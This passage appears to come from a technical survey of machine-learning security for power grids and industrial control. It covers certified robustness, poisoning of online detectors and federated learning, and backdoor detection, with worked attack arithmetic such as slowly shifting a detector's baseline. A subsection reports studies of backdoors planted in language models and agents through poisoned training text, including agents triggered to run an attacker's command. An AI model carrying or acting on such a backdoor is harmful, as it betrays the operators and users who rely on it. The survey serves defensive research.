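Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a reason why progress has been so slow. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in 3,072-dimensional space. For each class, they study the region of points that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the "cat" region, for example, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" reaches 90%.

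They measure the number of dimensions in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along independent directions:

$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

Three equal variances give a value of 3. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4, because most of the spread is in one direction. The other measure estimates dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples, and gives only a lower bound on the dimension for the networks.

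| | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network's region | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks' regions | about 250 | about 150 |

The standard network in the table has no robust accuracy. The region of inputs it assigns to each class extends in nearly every direction, and most of those inputs look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of the space that every picture is close to it. An attacker can then move a picture of a dog into the "cat" region with only a small change.

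They support this with a calculation on random ellipsoids. As an ellipsoid's dimension grows from low to full, its average squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50. By the same measure, two random points are about 512 apart.

Across 18 networks, lower-dimensional class regions were associated with higher robust accuracy. In the most robust networks, a few classes had regions of around 80 to 140 dimensions, and some samples from those regions were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

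This correlation does not prove that lowering the dimension would make a network robust. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to have a low dimension, and adversarial training could independently produce both robustness and smaller regions. The 90% confidence threshold alone could also shrink the regions of robust networks, because they are typically only 60–70% confident even about pictures they classify correctly.

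Fragility could also cause the high measured dimension, rather than result from it. If a network is fragile, a small change to noise is enough to make the network confidently classify it as "cat". The samples then stay close to the noise they started from, which spreads in every direction, so their measured dimension is high. Dimension is also different from size. Doubling every variance leaves the participation ratio unchanged, and a tiny ball has all 3,072 dimensions but is far from most pictures. A convincing test would lower the dimension directly, without training on attacks, and then measure robust accuracy.

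If this account is right, though, a power grid has an advantage over photographs. In the DC model of the 300-bus test grid, 1,122 readings depend on only 299 unknown angles. The chi-square test therefore rejects large changes in all but 299 of the 1,122 directions, whatever the learned detector does. Attacks of the form $a = Hc$ stay within those 299 directions, but checking whether the combination of angles is normal can narrow the attacker's options further.

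### Budgets that do not match real attackers

An intruder on a power grid is limited mainly by which meters they can reach, rather than by a small cap on how much they can change each reading. Training a model with the wrong limit can make it weaker against the attacker it will face.

The earlier linear example shows how. With the same inputs, (1, 0.5, 1), both sets of weights below give a score of 2, and the attacker again has to push that score below zero.

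| Weights | Change needed if the attacker moves every meter | Change needed if the attacker moves the best single meter |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | 0.83 | 2.5 |

Adversarial training with the usual budget would select the first set of weights, which makes the model depend entirely on one meter. An intruder who has reached only that meter can defeat this model by changing the reading by 1.0, whereas the model with equal weights would withstand a change of up to 2.5.

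The defender could train on attacks that change only a few sensor readings, but a plant with 200 sensors has about 2.5 billion possible sets of five. Grouping sensors by what a single break-in would expose makes the problem manageable. If the sensors are in 40 separately secured cabinets, for example, there are only 780 pairs to consider. That grouping would be wrong if one maintenance laptop connected to ten of the cabinets, because compromising the laptop would expose all ten.

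In markets, one value of $\varepsilon$ would describe very different attackers, because moving the average price by the same amount costs more in some shares than in others. There is also no natural way to assign an $\varepsilon$ to a false headline.

### Changing conditions and rare events

Adversarial training keeps a model's outputs stable near its training examples, but normal conditions change. A new solar farm can reverse the midday power flow on a line, and the model has not been trained to resist attacks around the new normal state. Robust accuracy figures go out of date for the same reason, much as Hoque and colleagues' detector scored worse on later data. Frequent retraining helps, but adversarial training makes each round take several times as much computation.

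Adversarial training is harder to apply to rare events. Suppose the pressure in a pipeline normally stays within 1% of its target, and a leak begins with a 2% drop. To make a detector resist attacks that alter readings by up to 3%, a defender lowers normal readings by up to that amount and still labels them "normal". This teaches the detector to ignore the start of a real leak. If the defender also trains it on attacked leak readings, the same 2% drop has to count as a leak too, and the detector cannot fit both labels. Because training minimises the average loss and normal readings are thousands of times more common, the detector will mostly choose "normal".

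The defender can give missed leaks more weight in the loss, but that brings back false alarms. Training against smaller perturbations avoids this conflict only if the attacker cannot make larger ones. If an attacker can produce the same readings as a real leak, training on those readings cannot separate the two. The operator then needs another measurement that the attacker does not control, such as the flow at each end of the pipe.

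## Proofs that small input changes cannot alter the output

A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter a particular model's output. The proof covers every such change, so it holds even against an attacker who has the model's weights and has read the proof. A model's robust accuracy, by contrast, can fall whenever someone finds a better attack.

Certificates are narrow in other respects. Many cover a single input, such as one snapshot of meter readings, and the next snapshot needs a new one. Others cover a whole region, such as every combination of demands between 60% and 100% of normal. Each applies to one kind of change and one budget, so a proof for changes of up to 2% in every reading gives no assurance against an attacker who changes one reading by 10%. A certificate also shows only that the output stays the same, and the output may be wrong. A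 detector that never raises an alarm would pass perfectly. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which they also have a proof. (Certificates against poisoned training data need different proofs.)

### Randomised smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier, however large. The defender runs the classifier on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value, and outputs the most common answer.

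Suppose the classifier gives the most common answer with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. No change to the input smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the final output. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual inputs.

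With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two $\Phi^{-1}$ terms are about 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. If every input runs from 0 to 1, an attacker would have to move one input by 32% of its range, or five inputs by 14% each, to reach this limit. Moving all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.6% each would also reach it. The guarantee therefore protects better against an intruder who controls a few sensors than against one who can alter every input.

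The proof works because changing the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and the shifted cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues showed that the shift lowers the top answer's probability most when the classifier's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the change. Even then, a change of 0.16 lowers that probability only from 90% to 74%. A change of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, at which point the majority can flip. They also proved that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

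Averaging over the random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did, does not help an attacker against smoothing, because the proof already applies to the majority answer over all possible draws.

The main drawback is repeated evaluation, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network and the defender has to estimate it by sampling. For CIFAR-10, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each picture to pick the likely answer and another 10,000 to estimate its probability, accepting a 0.1% chance of error. If the lower bound on that probability is under one half, the classifier abstains. A small network that takes a tenth of a millisecond per evaluation would need about a second for each input if it handled the copies one at a time. That is fast enough for a grid check once a minute but far too slow for a protective relay. Sampling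 also limits the radius that can be proved. With $\sigma = 0.25$, even 10,000 identical answers prove a radius of only about 0.80.

More noise gives larger radii but makes inputs harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of photographs at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. At a radius of 3.0, which needed four times as much noise, they certified 12%, with 44% clean accuracy. Progress since then has been fairly slow. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 19% at 2.0, and seven years later *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% at 1.5.

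In an industrial plant, noise that masks a small attack can also mask a small fault, such as the slight pressure drop at the start of a leak.

### Bounding the output of a network

Unlike smoothing, which uses only a model's outputs, bound propagation follows a range of inputs through the network's arithmetic, layer by layer. It is easiest for networks made of ReLU neurons, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise.

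Suppose a detector receives two readings, $x_1 = 0.9$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, and an attacker can move each by up to 0.4. The detector has two neurons and treats the readings as normal if its score $s$ is positive:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.1 .$$

Without an attack, $s$ is 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.9. The defender wants to prove that it stays above zero.

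The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1.3, and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.9. So $x_1 + x_2$ is at least 0.6, $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 1.2, and $s$ is at least 0.6 − 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.7. This bound is too low to prove anything because it is calculated with the lowest value of $x_1$ in one neuron and the highest in the other, although both neurons receive the same $x_1$.

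Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the inputs in the formula. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ is always positive, so $h_1$ equals it exactly. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ runs from −0.4 to 1.2, so the other neuron may be on or off. Over that range, its output never rises above the straight line $0.75(x_1 - x_2) + 0.3$. Substituting the line for $h_2$ gives

$$s \ge 0.25\,x_1 + 1.75\,x_2 - 0.4 ,$$

which is lowest at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, where it equals −0.1. That is much closer, but still inconclusive.

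The defender can finish the proof by treating the uncertain neuron's two states separately. If it is off, $s = x_1 + x_2 - 0.1$, which is at least 0.5. If it is on, $s = 2x_2 - 0.1$, which is at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so no allowed change can make the detector raise an alarm.

### Where verifiers become too slow

A branch-and-bound verifier automates this procedure. It bounds the output, splits an uncertain neuron or part of the input range into cases, and bounds the output in each case. It drops a case once its bound is positive and stops when no cases remain or it finds an actual input that breaks the rule. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of its straight lines to tighten the bounds. It can process tens of thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

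Each uncertain neuron can double the number of cases, so thirty could produce more than a billion. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the tool α,β-CROWN, given up to 1,000 seconds per picture, ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 image-classification tasks, and on 14% of those for one wide network. In the contest, it solved 38 of 60 tasks drawn from this set, many chosen for their difficulty, and no other tool solved more. Yet it solved all 18 tasks on a network with 138 million parameters. Some of those tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel, which probably left few neurons uncertain.

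Verifiers can also be wrong. Of more than 3,000 results from α,β-CROWN, the organisers counted one as incorrect, while another tool had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their numbers, so a result very close to the boundary may not hold in practice. The organisers eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

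### Verified networks for power grids

*Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis, 2019) was the first paper to verify neural networks for power systems. The networks predicted whether a grid would stay within its limits after losing a line. On a 9-bus grid, with three layers of 50 neurons, a proof took 5.5 seconds on average. On a 162-bus grid, with four layers of 100 neurons, the solver had not produced a result after 50 minutes. After 80% of the weights were set to zero and the network was retrained, the proof took 22 seconds and the network was still more than 99% accurate.

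That proof covered a whole region of inputs. It showed that, for a given level of demand, the network classifies the grid as unsafe whenever every generator and wind farm in its input is below 65.2% of its range. The true threshold is 66.2%. When generation was not required to match demand, the proof reached only 59.4%, because it also had to cover physically impossible inputs.

The same method can find attacks. On the 9-bus grid, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis added 1,152 adversarial examples from the solver to the training data, which raised test accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. They first had to check each example against a conventional calculation, because a small change in generation can make a safe grid unsafe, in which case the network's output should change.

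Later work verified neural networks for optimal power flow, the problem of choosing the cheapest output for each generator without breaking any grid limits. *Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) calculated guaranteed bounds on the worst violation of these limits for grids of up to 300 buses. The bounds were up to ten times larger than the worst violations found by sampling. The worst violations occurred at the edges of the training range, and training on a wider range than the network would face in use reduced them. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis, 2022) bounded prediction errors under the nonlinear AC equations for grids of up to 200 buses.

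In *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems*, Chevalier, Murzakhanov and Chatzivasileiadis (2023) applied α,β-CROWN to a network with 1,000 neurons for a 300-bus grid. They added layers that compute the worst violation of any generator limit, so a single run could check all 68. With the limits raised by 20% and each load free to vary by 25% in either direction, the verifier proved in 18 seconds that no limit would be broken. Gurobi, a general-purpose optimisation solver, had not finished after an hour. At the real limits, the verifier found a violation in about six seconds.

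Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, bounded the worst violations of a network with three layers of 250 neurons on a 793-bus grid. During training, they penalised the network for its worst possible violation, as estimated by bound propagation. This lengthened training from 20 to 28 hours but cut the provable worst voltage violation from 53 times the normal voltage, a figure that reflects very loose bounds, to 0.35 times. They concede that 0.35 may still be too high for wide use. The worst violation in 5,000 test cases was 0.05, so the true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35. They capped the search at 300 seconds on this grid, and more time might narrow that range. On a 57-bus grid, they proved that no line would exceed its limit.

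The 2026 contest included 69 power-flow tasks, on networks with 22 to 402 inputs and up to 680,000 parameters. The time limit averaged ten minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 68 tasks, producing 62 proofs and finding 6 violations. The designers had set up the tasks to ensure that a simple PGD attack found no violations, so testing with that attack alone would have missed all six. A basic tool that used bound propagation without branching solved only 17.

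### Why small models with physical limits suit verification

Grid models often have tens or hundreds of inputs and a few hundred neurons, which keeps the number of cases to check manageable. Their inputs also have real upper and lower limits. An operator can therefore verify the whole operating range before deployment. The proof adds no delay when the model is in use, so even a relay that must act within milliseconds could use a verified model.

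These studies verify power-flow and security models, but a defender could adapt the method to a detector of false data. An attack of the form $a = Hc$ changes the detector's input from $z$ to $z + Hc$. This is linear in $c$, so the defender can add $H$ as an extra first layer and run the verifier over $c$. On the 300-bus test grid, that reduces the number of inputs from 1,122 to 299. The proof would then cover every attack that leaves the residual unchanged, up to a chosen size.

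A defender could also hold all readings fixed except those from two sensor cabinets, which could take any value. At 18 seconds each, proofs for the 780 pairs of cabinets in the earlier plant example would take about four hours. But larger changes leave more neurons uncertain, so some of these proofs could take much longer. The defender would have to repeat the proofs after retraining the model or, for attacks built on $H$, after the grid's layout changes.

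If the attacker's allowed changes can imitate a real fault, some of them will change a good detector's answer, so no verifier can prove that the answer stays the same.

### Certified and measured accuracy on the same task

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is still far below the best robust accuracy measured with attacks. The table's first row shows the most robust adversarially trained model on RobustBench as of July 2026. The other rows show networks that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art in certified training, which trains networks to have tight bounds.

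| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | none reported |
| Seven-layer certified | 8/255 | 57.19% | – | 35.49% |
| Seven-layer certified | 2/255 | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| Wider certified | 2/255 | 85.37% | – | 60.28% |

Loose proofs explain little of the 40-point gap at 8/255. The verifier timed out on only 1.34% of the images for the seven-layer network, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.8%. The network is probably much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Certified training restricts what a network can learn, and it works best on networks far smaller than the top-ranked ones on RobustBench.

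Researchers are trying to combine the two approaches by training a certifiable network to imitate an adversarially trained one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports a new state of the art for ReLU networks with this method, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* uses a similar one.

Verification time is a bigger obstacle for the wider network at 2/255. It has higher clean accuracy than the narrower one but lower certified accuracy, and the verifier ran out of time on 14% of the pictures. Its true robust accuracy could be from 60% to almost 75%, so a faster verifier alone might raise its certified accuracy considerably.

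## Poisoned training data and models that keep retraining

A verifier takes a model's weights as given. If an attacker corrupted the data that produced those weights, the verifier may prove only that a wrong answer will stay the same. Training data therefore needs its own defences, especially in systems that retrain on recent measurements.

### What poisoning does and where the data comes in

Some poisoning attacks lower a model's accuracy on everything. The simplest way is to mislabel training examples, though the attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the data. In an early demonstration, researchers filled spam with words from legitimate email, so the filter learned to block real messages. Vassilev and colleagues note that defenders can usually spot such attacks because standard performance metrics drop.

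Targeted poisoning changes a model's outputs only in cases the attacker has chosen. A load forecaster might mispredict demand for one town on cold mornings but otherwise stay accurate, so its average error would hardly change. This makes targeted poisoning much harder to defend against, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for defending against attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs.

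A backdoor stays inactive until its trigger appears. A backdoored detector might classify a snapshot of the grid as normal whenever two particular meters show the same reading, and pass every test in which those readings differ.

Bad data can reach critical systems by several routes. Grid models learn from stored meter readings, so false readings can affect a model long after the intruder has lost access. Price models learn from recorded order books, which include any false orders. False posts can also mislead a trading agent in use, without any training. Many operators buy a trained model from a vendor and never see its training data. Utilities that are not allowed to pool their customers' data can instead share updates to a common model, and any of them could send a bad update.

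The documented incidents all involved models that kept updating. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay in 2016, after less than a day of learning from Twitter users. Someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make the service misclassify that family. The spammers who tried to poison Gmail's filter also relied on its continual retraining.

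### How a detector can learn to accept an attack

Suppose a detector's baseline is the mean of the last 100 readings from a sensor, and an alarm sounds when a reading is 3 units or more above it. The true value is steady at 0. An attacker who controls the sensor always reports 2.9 above the current baseline, so no alarm sounds. Each false reading replaces an old reading of 0, and after $k$ of them the baseline is

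$$b_k = 2.9\,(1.01^k - 1), \qquad k \le 100 .$$

After 72 false readings in a row, the baseline has passed 3. A reading of 6 now raises no alarm, although the original limit was 3. No single step moved the baseline by more than 0.06, so an operator watching the daily changes could easily mistake them for the effects of ageing equipment. Once the window holds only false readings, the baseline rises by about 0.06 per reading for as long as the attacker continues.

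The attacker gains much less if some of the readings are out of reach. If a fraction $p$ of the readings is false and the rest stay at 0, the baseline levels off where $b = p\,(b + 2.9)$, which gives

$$b = \frac{2.9\,p}{1-p} .$$

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies detectors that measure the distance from a running mean. It proves that poisoning works well against an unconstrained detector, but that suitable external constraints put a strict upper limit on the attacker's gain. A plant does not get this protection automatically, because an intruder who has replaced a sensor controls all of that sensor's readings.

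### Tests on network and plant detectors

Network operators faced this problem early. One common detector uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which traffic normally varies, and flags whatever falls outside them. An attacker can add junk traffic during training so the direction of a planned attack starts to look normal. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed that three such schemes greatly raised the attacker's chance of evading detection.

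The group's earlier tests had shown that a little junk traffic could weaken the detector. When trained on clean data, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled that rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker increased the junk by 5% a week, the chance of evasion reached 50% in three weeks.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied an autoencoder that detects attacks on industrial control systems, using recordings from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. The detector retrained on new readings, except those that had raised an alarm. The attacker controlled one sensor, knew everything about the detector, and wanted to hide one of seven planned attacks from it, such as reporting a falsely low water level so that a tank overflows.

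The simpler of their two methods moves the readings from normal towards the planned attack, taking smaller steps whenever a step would raise an alarm. When the detector examined two readings at a time, this method hid all seven attacks, six with no more than three poisoned sequences. When the detector examined 30 at a time, the method failed to hide one attack and needed between 5 and 39 poisoned sequences for the others.

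Using longer sequences made the detector only slightly worse at finding attacks. Its F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.846 with single readings and 0.828 with sequences of 30. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped. At the usual threshold, one or two poisoned sequences hid a slow, steady falsification of the tank level. At half that threshold, the same attack failed whenever the detector examined ten or more readings together. On this plant's data, the threshold could be cut to a quarter of its usual value without causing false alarms.

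The most promising defence ran two detectors together, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22, and either could raise an alarm. In tests on artificial signals, an attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to hide a large attack from the 2-reading detector alone and 5 to hide it from the 22-reading detector alone. Hiding it from both took 62 sequences, about six times as much data as the original training set.

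*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, tests an attacker with less knowledge. Poisoned data prepared for an autoencoder failed against a convolutional network in all 70 settings tested. It still weakened that network's response by a similar amount, so the result supports varying detector designs but not relying on secrecy.

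They also simulated a chemical plant whose controllers react to false readings. The controllers compensated for small and medium changes, and large ones set off safety alarms and shut the process down, so it was hard to find an attack that did damage without being noticed. Tests on fixed recordings leave out this reaction and probably make poisoning look easier than it is.

### Guarding and cleaning the data

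Access control limits who can add or change training data, and provenance records show where each item came from. An operator can have each meter sign its readings so that nobody can alter them unnoticed on the way to the archive, but a compromised meter will sign false readings too. Spare sensors may not help either. Kravchik and colleagues point out that redundant sensors usually share a location and a supplier, so an attacker who reaches one can reach the others.

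Provenance records are still useful after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces a model's error back to the training samples that caused it. If the records are good, the operator can then find all the other data from the same source.

Data sanitising removes suspicious samples before training. One early method drops any sample that lowers the model's accuracy when added. Others discard outliers, or train several models on different parts of the data and identify suspicious samples by a vote across the models. Rubinstein and colleagues' defence kept the outliers but reduced their influence. It measured how much traffic varied using a median-based statistic, which a few extreme values cannot move far.

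Robust statistics work only while false data is in the minority. Suppose the detector in the example used the median of the last 100 readings as its baseline. If the attacker could falsify only every third reading, the median would stay at 0. But if the attacker controls every reading, the median stays at 0 for 49 readings and then jumps, reaching 2.9 by the 51st. The mean takes 70 readings to reach 2.9.

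Trimming also removes rare but genuine events, such as heatwaves and equipment faults, because they look like outliers. A forecasting model trained without such days will be least accurate on them, when the operator needs it most.

Some backdoor samples are instead unusually easy to learn. A model tends to learn the link between trigger and answer quickly, so these samples often have a very low training loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses low loss to collect likely poisoned samples, but some clean samples have an equally low loss, so no fixed cut-off separates the two exactly. *RPP* (2026) is guaranteed to detect samples whose trigger is above a computed size, assuming that random noise makes the model less confident in the attacker's chosen answer. Vassilev and colleagues report that sanitising training data works best when the attacker has poisoned a fairly large share of it,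 and that some standard methods failed on malware classifiers when the poisoned samples had correct labels.

Poisoning cannot change frozen reference data, so an operator can use it to check how far a model has drifted. In the running example, the operator could store the original baseline and sound a second alarm if the current one drifts more than 1 unit from it. The attack would trigger this alarm at the 30th false reading. An attacker who knew the limit could stop just short of it, but could then shift the baseline by at most 1 unit. Equipment ages, so someone has to update the reference occasionally, preferably after checking the sensor against a separate instrument. A careless update would make any shift caused by poisoning a permanent part of the reference.

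An operator can also keep a locked set of recorded faults and attacks, and reject any retrained model that no longer detects them. This test would expose a detector that had learned to accept a known attack, but would miss a backdoor unless the set happened to include its trigger.

In a staged release, a retrained model first runs beside the old one without controlling anything, and engineers look at the cases where the two disagree. If trouble appears later, they roll back to a saved version. Slow poisoning can get through because each version differs only slightly from the last, so engineers should also compare the new model with a much older one. Rollback works only if a saved version predates the attack. The operator also has to remove the false readings from the archive, or the next retraining will poison the model again.

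### Averaging updates from many utilities

In federated learning, each participant trains a shared model on its own data and sends only the weight changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and sends back the new model. This keeps raw customer data with each utility, but it leaves the server with no training data to inspect.

Suppose nine of ten utilities send updates that raise a weight in their shared model by 0.1, and the tenth, which is compromised, sends a change of 10. The mean change is 1.09, almost all of it from the compromised utility, while the median is 0.1. Robust averaging rules use the median or a similar statistic, or try to identify and exclude malicious updates. Clipping caps the size of each update, so a participant can't outweigh the rest by scaling up its change.

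An attacker can evade robust averaging by sending updates that stay within the normal range. If honest updates vary between 0.05 and 0.15, a steady 0.15 looks unremarkable but still pulls the average up in every round. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers have bypassed robust averaging by making inconspicuous updates part of the attack's objective. Clipping updates and adding noise reduce the damage but usually lower accuracy too. Robust rules can also penalise honest participants, such as a utility whose updates are unusual because it has far more solar power than its neighbours.

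An attacker usually has to control a large fraction of the participants to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. Backdoors are easier to plant but often fade when the compromised participant stops contributing. They last longer if the attacker puts them in weights that the model rarely uses.

### Certificates against poisoned samples

Levine and Feizi devised Deep Partition Aggregation, a provable defence. The defender splits the training data into groups, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned sample belongs to only one group, so it can corrupt only one vote.

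Suppose 50 models vote 32 to 18 that a snapshot is an attack, and a tie goes to the original winner. Each corrupted model can take one vote from the winner and give it to the other side, which narrows the gap of 14 by 2. Seven altered samples can at worst produce a 25–25 tie, so they cannot change the answer. Eight might. In general, the answer is safe against

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B}{2} \right\rfloor$$

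altered samples, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up. The proof holds whatever the altered samples contain. It does require a rule for assigning samples to groups that the attacker cannot influence. If altering a sample could also move it to another group, it might corrupt two models and would have to count twice.

Seven samples is very little for a sensor that reports every second. If the defender assigned readings to groups at random, the 72 false readings in the earlier example would end up in about 38 of the 50 groups. Grouping readings by source would suit a grid better. If all the data from one substation went into the same group, the same vote would withstand seven compromised substations, however many readings each falsified. But each model would then be trained on only a few substations and might perform poorly on the others.

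The main drawback is that small groups of examples don't reach most of the models. Each of the 50 models sees 2% of the data, so if a plant had recorded only four faults, at least 46 of the models would train without an example of one.

### Backdoors in language models

Trading agents and other systems that read text usually start from a language model trained on text from the web, where anyone can publish. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can feasibly poison such training data through public discussion pages.

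Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a large model as in a small one. Researchers had long assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would protect the largest models because they train on the most. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

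The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that uses software tools. No attempt to plant a backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and most attempts began to succeed at around 1,000. Adding clean data to a poisoned set therefore does not reduce the threat.

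Some backdoors, though, require more poisoned data in larger models. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), the share of fine-tuning data that had to be poisoned was 3% for a model with 7 billion parameters, 5% for one with 13 billion and 10% for one with 30 billion.

Making a model take harmful actions also seems to require more poison than making it produce gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models from scratch on text that was 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for a model less than half that size and 13.1% for the smallest.

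That share of poison is about half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. On clean prompts, the poisoned models almost never ran the command, and they scored as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

Further training on clean data weakens some backdoors but does not reliably remove them. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors faded slowly. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a robot-control model still worked 73.4% of the time after 5,000 steps of clean training, down from 86.4%, and attributes part of that drop to the robot getting worse at its tasks in general. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check each action before an agent carries it out than to guarantee clean data.

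### When a defender can find a backdoor

Some defenders search a finished model for a trigger by looking for one small pattern that pushes many different inputs to the same answer. This has worked for fixed patterns in images, but it can miss a trigger that changes with the input, such as a relation between two meter readings.

Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that whoever trains a model can use a digital signature scheme to plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find by querying the model, unless the test breaks the signature scheme. For certain types of model, they also gave another method that hides a backdoor even from a defender with full access to the weights, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe.

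The defender has a better chance when judging a particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, describe this as a game. The attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a model so that it errs on the trigger but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender then sees a model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the type of model, which is the largest number of inputs that such models can label in every possible way. With unlimited computing, the best probability of success is

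$$\max\!\big(\tfrac12,\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and detection is nearly certain.

The defender trains several fresh models, each on a new small sample of the suspect model's answers, and has them vote on the input in question. The samples rarely include an altered answer, so the vote usually matches what the original model would have output. If the vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

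This can take impractically long for complex models. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Christiano and colleagues prove that no fast method works for every circuit of reasonable size. For decision trees of reasonable size, they give a defence that takes no longer than running the tree once, but it requires every possible input to be equally likely, which isn't true of meter readings.

An attacker who can only poison data has fewer ways to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. A defender with full access to the model needs no more labelled examples than the attacker used. The attacker therefore cannot use this method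 to install a trigger rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Those examples are hard to get. A utility might collect some after an incident, when it knows which inputs caused the failures, but it is unlikely to have any beforehand. Kaneko's result also does not cover backdoors that a vendor or intruder writes directly into the weights. An operator that cannot trust its vendor would do better to train a new model on its own data than to search the purchased one for a backdoor.

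## How a deployed model is copied through its answers

Khaw and colleagues recommend keeping a substation detector's weights confidential, but this protects the model only while nobody can rebuild it. An attacker can sometimes work out equivalent weights, or train a good enough imitation, just by sending the model inputs and recording its answers.

### What counts as a copy

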